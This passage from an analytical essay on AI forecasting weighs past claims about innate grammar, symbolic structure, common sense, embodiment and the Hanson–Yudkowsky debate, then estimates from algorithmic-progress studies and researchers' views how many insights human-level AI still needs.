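Suppose a network had a 10% chance of learning something according to the theory and a 60% chance according to its rival. If the network learns it, the odds on the theory relative to its rival fall to a sixth of what they were. If the chance was 60% according to both, the odds don't change. Someone who works out a theory's implications only after seeing the result can choose whichever probability suits them.

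### Innate grammar

Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, English speakers move the second *is* to the front. A child could instead have guessed that the first *is* moves, which gives "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" Both rules work for simple sentences such as "The dog is hungry".

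Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. Many possible rules fit what a child hears, and the input is too sparse and noisy to eliminate most of the wrong ones. Because children reliably arrive at the right one anyway, they must have inborn biases, specific to language, that lead them to it. Chomsky calls these biases Universal Grammar.

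By one count, sentences that distinguish the two question rules make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, while Yang and colleagues count 0.22%. But a child who hears 10 million words in five-word sentences hears 2 million sentences, and 0.22% of those is 4,400. The argument is stronger for a rule about *wanna*. English speakers can turn "When do you want to laugh?" into "When do you wanna laugh?", but they can't do the same to "Who do you want to laugh?" Children know this by about age four, though nobody tells them.

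In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the psychologist Piantadosi (2024) points out that developers built none of the proposed innate principles into language models. The models learned only by predicting text, yet they use complicated grammar correctly, and ChatGPT formed the accordion question without difficulty in early 2023. Some linguists had claimed to prove such learning impossible, including in his own undergraduate textbook, which argued that parts of syntax must be innate because nobody could learn an infinite system from examples.

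One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, so Piantadosi is right on that point. But Chomsky's argument was about children, who get far less data. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than the models do, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Piantadosi concedes that the gap is at least a few thousandfold, but predicts that small changes to the networks would let them learn from little data.

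Yang and colleagues tested this by training networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Transcribed speech made up about three quarters of the three smaller sets. Estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million. They tested the networks on four rules that linguists consider hard to learn from the input, including question formation and *wanna* contraction. The networks did better than chance after 10 million words, but they improved more slowly than children do as the data grew. This comparison is rough, because researchers test children and networks differently.

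They also gave the networks three kinds of helpful bias, two of them specific to language. These improved the networks' grammar overall but didn't consistently help with the four rules. So a learner can begin to find the right rules without inborn grammar, even from only as many words as a child encounters. Nobody has yet shown why children learn so much faster. The reason may have little to do with grammar, since models also need far more data than people to learn other skills.

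### Impossible languages

Chomsky and two colleagues also claimed, in a 2023 newspaper article, that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is one that breaks rules all human languages are thought to share, for example by placing a word according to how many words come before it. If models learn both kinds equally well, they can't explain why human languages have the form they do.

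Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by altering English text and training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version. In one version, they shuffled the words of every sentence at random. In another, they applied a fixed shuffle that depended on the sentence's length. In others, they reversed all or part of a sentence, or moved a verb's ending to four words after the verb. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

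The model learned ordinary English best. The shuffled languages were much harder to learn and the reversed ones only slightly harder, while the counting languages had almost the same overall perplexity as English. In a closer test, the model predicted the verb ending better in its natural place than four words later. Kallini and colleagues concluded that Chomsky's claim was wrong, and suggested that the model learns languages more easily when related words are close together.

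Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hard languages were simply random or more complex. This is true of the random shuffle. Ten different words can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so specifying a random order takes about 22 bits, or 2.2 bits per word, that no learner could predict. The fixed shuffle is a better test because it is reversible, so it contains the same information as English. But it requires the model to learn a separate arbitrary order for each sentence length, which would be hard for any learner.

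Another objection, from the linguist Tim Hunter, is that the experiment doesn't compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence (cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, 2025). In Chomsky's theory, human grammar works on phrases instead of word positions. In the control language, the verb's ending comes right after the verb, which a learner can also treat as a counting rule with a count of zero.

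Later studies disagree. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that models learn natural languages better than impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to more languages and found no stable boundary between the two, and models sometimes learned the impossible version more easily. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference also shrinks in larger models. The table gives the increase in perplexity over the matching version of English.

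| Altered language | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

The larger models had already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered languages. They may have learned to decode a scrambled form of English, which is easier than learning a language from nothing, so the last column is weak evidence about how a large model would do if it were trained on the altered languages from scratch.

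If large models turn out to learn impossible languages about as well as possible ones, Chomsky will have been right about the models. But they would also have learned English without a preference for human languages, so such a preference can't be necessary when there is enough data. Bowers and Mitchell's best point would still stand, because lacking that preference could be why the models need so much data.

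It is also unclear how different people are. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites experiments in which a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to impossible rules. But according to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics by co-authors of Kallini's study, the volunteers in one of those experiments learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. The reply concludes that language models count against the view that innate biases must be rigid and specific to language, but not against innate biases in general. That seems right to me.

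### Symbolic structure

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In a 1988 paper, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by saying that the mind works on symbols, which stay the same when they move to another place in a structure. They argued that a neural network could just as easily learn one sentence without the other, so a theory based on networks doesn't explain why people always understand both. They didn't say that networks could never be systematic, but they would count a network that had to be systematic as one way of implementing a symbol system.

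That theory rules out very little, so a successful network can hardly refute it. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more testable claim in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, that standard networks extend a rule only to cases resembling their training examples. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. Given 1111, a person would see at once that the rule is to copy it, but the network returns 1110 because nothing in its training required a 1 in the last position.

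In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test of the same weakness. A network must translate 20,910 commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When the commands were split randomly between training and testing, recurrent networks (an older design that reads one word at a time) scored 99.8%. When the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8%. When training included "jump" only by itself but other verbs in every combination, the best score on commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%, so the networks had evidently not learned what "twice" means in general.

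In 2022, researchers at Google gave a large OpenAI model 14 examples showing how to break a command into parts and translate each part in turn. The model scored 99.7% on the longer commands. It scored only 16% with a standard step-by-step prompt, so it can't simply have memorised the published answers. But the researchers supplied the method for breaking up the commands, and an ordinary program expanded the model's shorthand into the full list of actions.

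Lake and Baroni showed in 2023 that a small transformer with no built-in symbolic machinery could also pass the "jump" test after training on many artificial tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. It still failed completely on the longer sequences. In the same study, people who learned invented words from a few examples gave the fully systematic answer about 81% of the time, so perfect systematicity is too high a standard for a model of human thought.

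The clearest failure of systematicity in a large model concerns stored facts. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn said a network might show this pattern and a person would not, although people also find some facts easier to recall in one direction. The models had no such trouble when the fact was in the prompt, so a model can handle text in its prompt systematically without storing facts systematically.

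Marcus argued in 2025 that systems such as OpenAI's o3 had accidentally vindicated him, because they write and run computer programs, which are explicit operations on symbols. He had long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, so he deserves some credit for the prediction. But a network's use of programs doesn't prove that its own reasoning needs symbols.

It is fairer to test the models without such tools. DeepSeek's model learned to solve most of the problems in a mathematics competition by writing out its reasoning in words, with no program to do the calculations. Marcus could answer that written reasoning is itself a string of symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably agree. If so, large networks need symbols, but nobody has to design the rules for using them, because the networks learn those rules in training. If the theory survives in this form, engineers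 have much less to discover than they once had reason to expect.

### Common sense

AI researchers long assumed that people would have to write down the millions of ordinary facts a machine would need, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Douglas Lenat began doing this in the 1980s with Cyc, a database of facts connected by logic. Lenat (1995) wrote that the project was nearing the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and that his hopes for both in the next ten years were "very high". The company behind Cyc now claims it has 25 million axioms.

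Lenat clearly predicted that machines would need Cyc's facts to learn to use language, but they learned from raw text. His belief that a system needs an enormous amount of knowledge holds up much better than his belief about where that knowledge would come from.

In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd schemas as a test of whether a machine had common sense. In one of them, a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it is too large", and the machine has to work out which of the two is too large. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the machine has to know something about objects and containers. The designers also tried to choose questions that nobody could answer by searching for words that often occur together.

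In a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, the best program got 58% right. A few years later, as Piantadosi notes, language models were scoring over 90%. But "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", co-written by two of the test's designers, argues that common sense had still not been solved. The original set had fewer than 300 questions, and they were on the web, so they could have been in a model's training data. Some also contained unintended clues, since certain adjectives are used more often with one of the two possible answers than with the other.

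Paired questions help expose such clues. A program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both versions, so it scores 50% on single questions but never gets a whole pair right. A program that gets 90% of single questions right, and whose mistakes are independent, gets both versions right 81% of the time. WinoGrande, a 2019 set of about 44,000 similar questions, excluded those that a program could answer from word associations. A model that scored 90.1% on the original questions scored at most 79.1% on the new ones, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, which closed more than half of that gap.

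Both results show that a machine can answer these questions without anyone writing down the facts, which is what matters for the number of missing insights. They don't show that the models reason about trophies and suitcases as people do. The designers inferred from the way people solve the schemas that nothing simpler would work, a common mistake that Benson-Tilsen's "missing update" describes well. A better test would give a system weeks of unfamiliar work and check whether it notices what everyone takes for granted when no question draws attention to it.

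### Bodily experience

Other theorists thought that no amount of text could be enough, because words get their meaning from what people see and do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1970s that human intelligence depends on having a body. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the argument about language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to answer in place of one of the people. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

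They also made a testable prediction. When GPT-2 couldn't correctly complete "Three plus five equals", they said that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could add three-digit numbers.

Bender and Koller's best reply is that arithmetic was a side issue. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, which a system given only words can't access. This position is consistent, but it follows from the definition, so no performance could count against it. It also doesn't limit what a model can do, since a model could give good advice about bears without understanding the word in this sense.

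Piantadosi thinks that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words, and that a model can learn those relations from text. As evidence, he cites work in which a few labelled examples were enough to connect a model's words to things in the world, at least in simple domains such as colour. The structure of text must therefore partly resemble the structure of what it describes. But the people who wrote the text had bodies, so the model may be drawing on their experience indirectly. A language model shows that a system can acquire a good deal of intelligence without having a body, but not that intelligence could have arisen without bodies.

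Yang and colleagues note that blind children learn language normally, so sight isn't necessary for learning it. But researchers couldn't ethically raise a child without any bodily experience, and today's leading models don't provide a clean test either, because companies train them on images as well as text. The claim that bodily experience matters is most plausible for physical skills. Years of moving around may partly explain why a learner driver needs so much less practice than Waymo's driving system. Human-level AI, as defined here, covers only intellectual work, so a lack of bodily experience need not be a bottleneck unless such experience also helps people learn that work quickly.

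### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson also made predictions about how AI would develop, which they debated in blog posts in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011. Their exchange was published as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. They mainly disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world. The answer depends partly on how many insights AI needs, because an AI working alone might find a few deep insights overnight but could hardly find thousands of small ones that quickly.

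Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them important, separated the AI of the time from superhuman ability. He believed that intelligence depends on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. Hanson thought that powerful insights about architecture were rare and that useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community. He expected advanced AI to get its abilities mainly from computing power and accumulated knowledge (which he called "content").

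In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn looks for predictions in the debate that later events have tested, and gives each point to the person whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened.

| Prediction, in Yudkowsky's form | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky was right |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky looks right, but both were very unsure |
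| AIs won't easily share what they have learned | Hanson was right that they would |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson was right that they would |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right to stress computing power |
| The right architecture makes human knowledge unimportant | Hard to call |
| Simple architectures will work in many domains | Yudkowsky probably didn't predict it |
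| A few deep insights will be enough | Hard to call, since it depends on the interpretation |

Overall, 1a3orn thinks Hanson did a little better. The judgment about computing power is the best supported. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ran existing algorithms on graphics chips, which made a much larger network practical.

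The verdict on sharing is less certain. Researchers can usefully average the parameters of two networks, but mostly when both started from the same partly trained network. A commenter who would have sided with Yudkowsky on this point noted that companies usually train a new language model from scratch. Ideas have spread far more easily than learned knowledge, and nearly every company now uses some form of transformer.

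1a3orn leans towards Hanson on the number of insights, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. One commenter objected that the key idea behind the transformer was very simple, and expected that somebody would soon match GPT-4 with simple code and at most two real insights beyond GPT-3. The commenter said that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of awkward fixes that later turn out to be unnecessary. If so, counting the improvements in a new product exaggerates how many ideas it needed.

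Another commenter imagined sending either modern chips or the transformer paper back to researchers in 2008. The commenter guessed that with only the chips, they might have needed many years to reach GPT-3, but that with only the paper, they would have got a long way quickly because they would have known what hardware to build. 1a3orn replied by asking for an example of anything important that had worked without large amounts of computing power. Both can be right, since an idea and the hardware to run it may each be useless alone.

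The transformer doesn't fit either man's prediction very well. It was one general design, which is closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than to Hanson's. But Google's researchers found it while trying to improve translation, not by understanding intelligence, and it became powerful only after companies trained it with huge amounts of computing power and human writing. Researchers can measure how much it improved on earlier designs, but even a large improvement wouldn't make it a theory of thought.

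Hanson was right that content would matter but wrong about how machines would get it. As the commenter Zack_M_Davis points out, Hanson expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, and he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He got the order wrong, and although the raw-data approach hasn't quite produced human-level intelligence, it looks much more plausible than it did in 2008.

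Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 supported his position because it was simpler and more general than even he had argued. 1a3orn couldn't find a clear version of that prediction in the debate, so it counts for little as a test of his views. Yudkowsky's views in 2008 implied that AI would need few insights and little hardware, while Hanson's implied that it would need a lot of hardware and many specialised parts. Neither had clearly proposed the combination that worked, a rather simple design with enormous resources.

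| Claim | Prediction made in advance | Result so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning grammar requires innate, language-specific rules | No learner without them will find the right rules | False with web-scale data, and networks beat chance with child-scale data | What makes children learn faster |
| Models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones | Equal learning of both | Mixed, with a gap that shrinks in larger models | Large models trained from scratch on languages of equal complexity |
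| Thought requires symbolic structure | Fodor and Pylyshyn made no firm prediction, while Marcus expected failure outside the training range | Early networks failed on SCAN, and later ones passed much of it | Whether large networks develop symbols internally |
| Common sense must be written by hand | Cyc will open the way to language understanding | False | Reliable common sense in long, unfamiliar work |
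| Understanding requires a body | Text-only models can't do simple arithmetic | False for arithmetic | Whether bodily experience explains how quickly people learn |
| A few deep insights are enough (Yudkowsky) | Algorithms will matter far more than hardware | Wrong about hardware, partly right about general designs | Whether the remaining insights are few |
| Progress comes from content and many small insights (Hanson) | AIs will use Cyc before ordinary text | Wrong about Cyc, right about content and hardware | Whether small improvements can go all the way to human-level AI |

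## Estimating how many insights remain

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI needed a few deep insights or thousands of small ones, neither had measurements that could settle it. Researchers have since tried to estimate how much of language models' progress came from better methods and how much from computing power and data. Their estimates give a rough idea of how large past insights were and how often they came. Some forecasters have used the rate of past insights to predict when people will find the remaining ones.

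### Dividing up past progress

A better method reaches the same loss with less compute, so the reduction in compute measures the improvement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this reduction from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction from 2014 to 2023.

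The compute that companies actually used grew about a million-fold in the same period. The two factors multiply, so they should be compared by their logarithms. By that measure, hardware and spending account for a little under two thirds of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues also averaged each factor's contribution over different orders of introducing the factors. By this method, scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

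The method can't separate better algorithms from better training data. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, a lead author, later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting this assumption might cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. His best guess, which includes the later training stages, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he says these numbers might change from day to day.

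Two other estimates are close to the 2024 one, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is a coincidence. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and a study of AI prices found about threefold. The paper converts these figures into halving times of six and seven and a half months, compared with eight months for the 2024 estimate. The 2024 estimate and Amodei's concern the cost of training a model, while the price study concerns the cost of running one, which has fallen mostly because companies train small models to copy large ones.

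### Ideas that pay only at scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 7 compared with earlier designs, which is about a fifth of all the algorithmic progress they measured. Their statistical model made this advantage nearly the same at every scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption. They trained transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, the most widely used recurrent networks before 2017. They also trained a "retro" transformer without most of the refinements added since. The refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but the LSTM fell further behind as the networks grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

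Suppose that an LSTM's loss above the floor falls with compute *C* as $C^{-\alpha}$, and a transformer's as $C^{-\beta}$, where β is larger. The factor *G* by which the transformer saves compute is then

$$G(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents were equal, *G* would be constant. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

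An idea can behave like this if it removes an obstacle that matters more as systems grow. An LSTM has to compress all earlier text into a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can access any earlier word directly. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs matched transformers at predicting words near the beginning of a passage but not later ones. The Chinchilla rule is another example. It nearly agrees with the older rule for small training runs, which the older rule was derived from, but differs from it more and more as runs get larger.

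Extended to the compute of leading models in 2023, the measurements give a total saving of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6× | 12% |

By this count one idea produced most of the progress, which favours Yudkowsky's side of the old argument more than Hanson's. But the largest number in the table, 352, is the least certain, because the transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTM's curve had to be extended about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, since few people have studied how to scale them. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and better data or many small improvements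 could account for the difference.

Measured efficiency can also rise without any new ideas. A series of increasingly large transformers appears to show continuing algorithmic progress when compared with an LSTM, but only a one-time gain from a change of design when compared with an ordinary transformer. Someone who extrapolates the measured trend may therefore mistake expected growth in computing power for a steady supply of insights.

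This also makes new ideas harder to recognise. At very small scales, all the methods Gundlach and colleagues tested together reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of only about 8. A researcher with a small budget could easily discard an idea that would be very valuable in a large training run.

### New sources of data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest budget, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

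These gains overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, but when Patel and Han used the newest text and the newest recipe together, the improvement was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap. The separate savings from the improvements they studied multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined saving was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate benefits of many insights can therefore exaggerate what they achieved together.

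Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their small experiments couldn't measure this. Small models also have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering may matter less for a frontier model. And most of the collections were different selections from the same web crawl, which filtering can improve only so much.

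Beren Millidge made a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. He cited new attention designs from DeepSeek and a new optimiser, Muon, which adjusts a network's parameters during training. He counted reinforcement learning as partly a breakthrough in data, because it needed a good pretrained model to start from.

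In his 2025 essay *There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets*, the AI researcher Jack Morris counts four breakthroughs and matches each with a source of data it made usable. Deep networks used ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and transformers used the text of the web. Training on human preferences used people's judgements of what makes a good answer, and reasoning models learned from programs that check answers. The underlying techniques were mostly decades old, so Morris thinks the next breakthrough will come from another source of data, perhaps video or robots' sensors, and that people spend too much effort on new methods for the old data.

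To support this, he describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same text. He argues that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it. That may be true in principle, but an LSTM that needs hundreds of times as much compute to learn the same thing is useless in practice. Learning from web text required a network that could do it with the compute available, so the transformer did more than provide access to the data.

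If Morris is right, roughly one insight is missing for each valuable kind of experience that nobody has yet found a way to train on. This is more hopeful for AI companies than if the missing insights were unknown principles of thought, because the companies can name the candidate kinds of experience. It is less hopeful if the missing experience is ordinary work over months or years, which rarely comes with a score.

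### The Median Group's model

The Median Group, a small research group, built the best-known model that forecasts AI by counting insights. The group defines an insight as an advance in understanding that improves what machines can do without using more resources. It listed past discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM. According to a review of forecasts by Epoch AI, the group fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945, so the model assumes that insights keep arriving at a constant rate. The user then supplies a probability distribution for the fraction of the necessary insights already found.

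With the settings in that review, the model gives a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The median is later than the year 3000. A simplified version shows where such a strange result comes from. Suppose that research has gone on for *T* years at a constant rate, and that the total number of insights required follows a Pareto distribution, which allows for very large totals. The chance of finding the rest within *t* more years is

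$$P(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent *a* controls how much probability the model assigns to an enormous total. If research began in 1945 and the forecast starts in 2020, *T* is 75. An exponent of 0.22 then gives about 3% by 2030, 7% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median around the year 3700. These figures are close to the published output. If *a* is 1, the same history gives 12%, 29% and 52% by the same dates. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about how many insights might be needed, not from the historical list.

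Assuming a constant rate has only a modest effect on the estimate. If insights arrived twice as fast from 2020 on, the chance by 2100 in the pessimistic version would rise from 15% to 22%. The rate could also fall if researchers have already found the easy ideas. There is also no clear standard for which discoveries count, and people could reasonably disagree about whether training on human preferences is as significant as the LSTM.

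The model's more serious weakness is its assumption that more computing power can't advance AI for long without new insights. The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is hard to explain on that assumption, because the design hardly changed. When Epoch AI staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted them, this model received 0.03 and Ajeya Cotra's model based on computing power received 0.50. The low weight seems deserved, though it comes from a poll of colleagues rather than a test of the models.

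### How fast a few missing insights could arrive

A forecaster can avoid the Pareto distribution by choosing the number of missing insights directly. If the insights arrive at random at a steady average rate, the Erlang formula used earlier for Benson-Tilsen's forecast gives the chance that all of them arrive within five years.

| Missing insights | At 0.5 a year | At 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 99% |
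| Three | 46% | 88% |
| Ten | 0.03% | 3% |

The lower rate is roughly Abram Demski's. Doubling it matters a great deal if three insights are missing, but hardly changes the outlook if one or ten are.

People also have to use the same standard for what counts as an insight when they estimate how many are missing and how often they arrive. Counting every useful refinement raises both figures. One missing insight at 0.5 a year and ten smaller ones at five a year both take two years on average. The chance of finishing within five years is 92% for the one large insight and more than 99.9% for the ten small ones, because variation in the individual waits averages out. Learning that AI needs many small ideas is therefore no reason by itself to expect a longer wait, unless those ideas are as hard to find as the large ones were.

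### Continual learning

The candidate researchers name most often is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills during use. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so the model can keep notes but doesn't improve with practice as a new employee would.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that a system can't acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose one network learns a game by playing it a million times, and another tries to predict its moves. To predict the late moves, the imitator needs the strategies the player has discovered. If the imitator's own parameters are fixed, it must in effect rerun the player's entire learning process inside its temporary memory. Byrnes thinks no practical language model could do this. Longer inputs don't solve the problem, because a model can read a record of what happened without having learned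 from it.

The best reply is that companies no longer rely on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters according to the results of its own attempts, and a company could in principle continue this after release. The obstacles may be mainly commercial. Each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and would lose what that copy had learned when the company released a better model a few months later. This explanation fits Gwern Branwen's view that continual learning works in research but nobody uses it.

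Byrnes grants that his argument about imitation doesn't rule out turning the later training into real continual learning, although he doubts anyone can. Speed would also matter. A system that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that the person learns from 5 or 10. Updating its parameters during use would technically be continual learning, but it would be of little help in an office.

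### Learned world models

Yann LeCun thinks language models can't plan reliably because they lack a good model of how the world works. To plan, a system has to predict what each possible action would lead to. Words leave out most of what matters for this, such as how objects move when pushed. Predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will flutter, so his networks predict abstract summaries that leave out such detail.

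There is some evidence that this works. V-JEPA 2, a system that he and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, picking up objects and moving them to a goal shown in a picture. The tasks are simple, but it is impressive that the system needed so little robot data.

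LeCun's critics answer that a network may have to develop a world model to predict text or actions well, even if no one designs one into it. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network learned to represent the state of the board internally, and changing that representation changed the moves it predicted. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the rules of unfamiliar games also suggest that a model can work out how a small world behaves and plan in it.

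LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes one word after another. His argument uses the same arithmetic that janus applied to long tasks, and it assumes that the model can't notice a mistake and go back. DeepSeek's model learned to notice its mistakes and go back. LeCun's approach may well be better for robots, but the case for it is weaker for purely intellectual work.

### Better generalisation

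Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is a notable critic because he did as much as anyone to promote scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

Sutskever's example is two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first, with even more practice, which would explain why they do so well on tests but do ordinary work badly. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce another, then bring back the first when someone points that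 out. Sutskever believes that people learn by some principle that machines could use too, but he declined to say what he thinks it is, so outsiders can't judge it, just as they can't judge Yudkowsky's unpublished ideas.

Companies can instead supply so much varied practice that poor generalisation stops mattering. Patel and Han's results are consistent with this, since better text helped their models more than better methods did. Models have also improved at some unfamiliar tasks since the interview, including the games in ARC-AGI-3, but this is hard to interpret because they may have been trained on similar games. This approach is also poorly suited to new kinds of work.

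Sutskever's candidate for a missing insight overlaps heavily with Byrnes's. A system that generalised as well as a person would need few examples, so learning during use would become practical. One idea might supply both abilities, and perhaps a better way of modelling the world too. At 0.5 insights a year, the chance of finding every missing idea within five years is 92% if there is one and 46% if there are three. A list of things that models do badly doesn't show how many ideas are missing.

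### Amodei and Hassabis

The heads of two leading AI companies disagree about whether any large idea is missing. Dario Amodei has long believed that enough compute, varied data and a training goal that keeps working at scale matter much more than clever techniques. *The case for AGI by 2030* records that in 2023 he thought that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He later wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

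In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei put the chance of such systems within ten years at about 90%. He thought companies might not need continual learning for most of this, and that they had a good chance of solving it within a year or two anyway. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He now considers this a reason to slow down.

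Demis Hassabis, by contrast, thinks there is an even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance that a system would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He pointed out that programming and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science because their results are easier to check, and that thinking of a good question is harder than answering one.

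These two estimates imply that Hassabis expects more delay than the illustrative rates would produce. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing, a 25% chance that one idea is and a 25% chance that two are. At 0.5 ideas a year, the chance of having everything within five years would be 91%. For his estimate to be only 50%, he must expect big ideas to take much longer, or expect a lot of work after the last one is found. Both men run companies that benefit when investors believe AI will soon become very powerful, though this gives neither an obvious reason to prefer one account of the missing ideas.

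### Surveys of researchers

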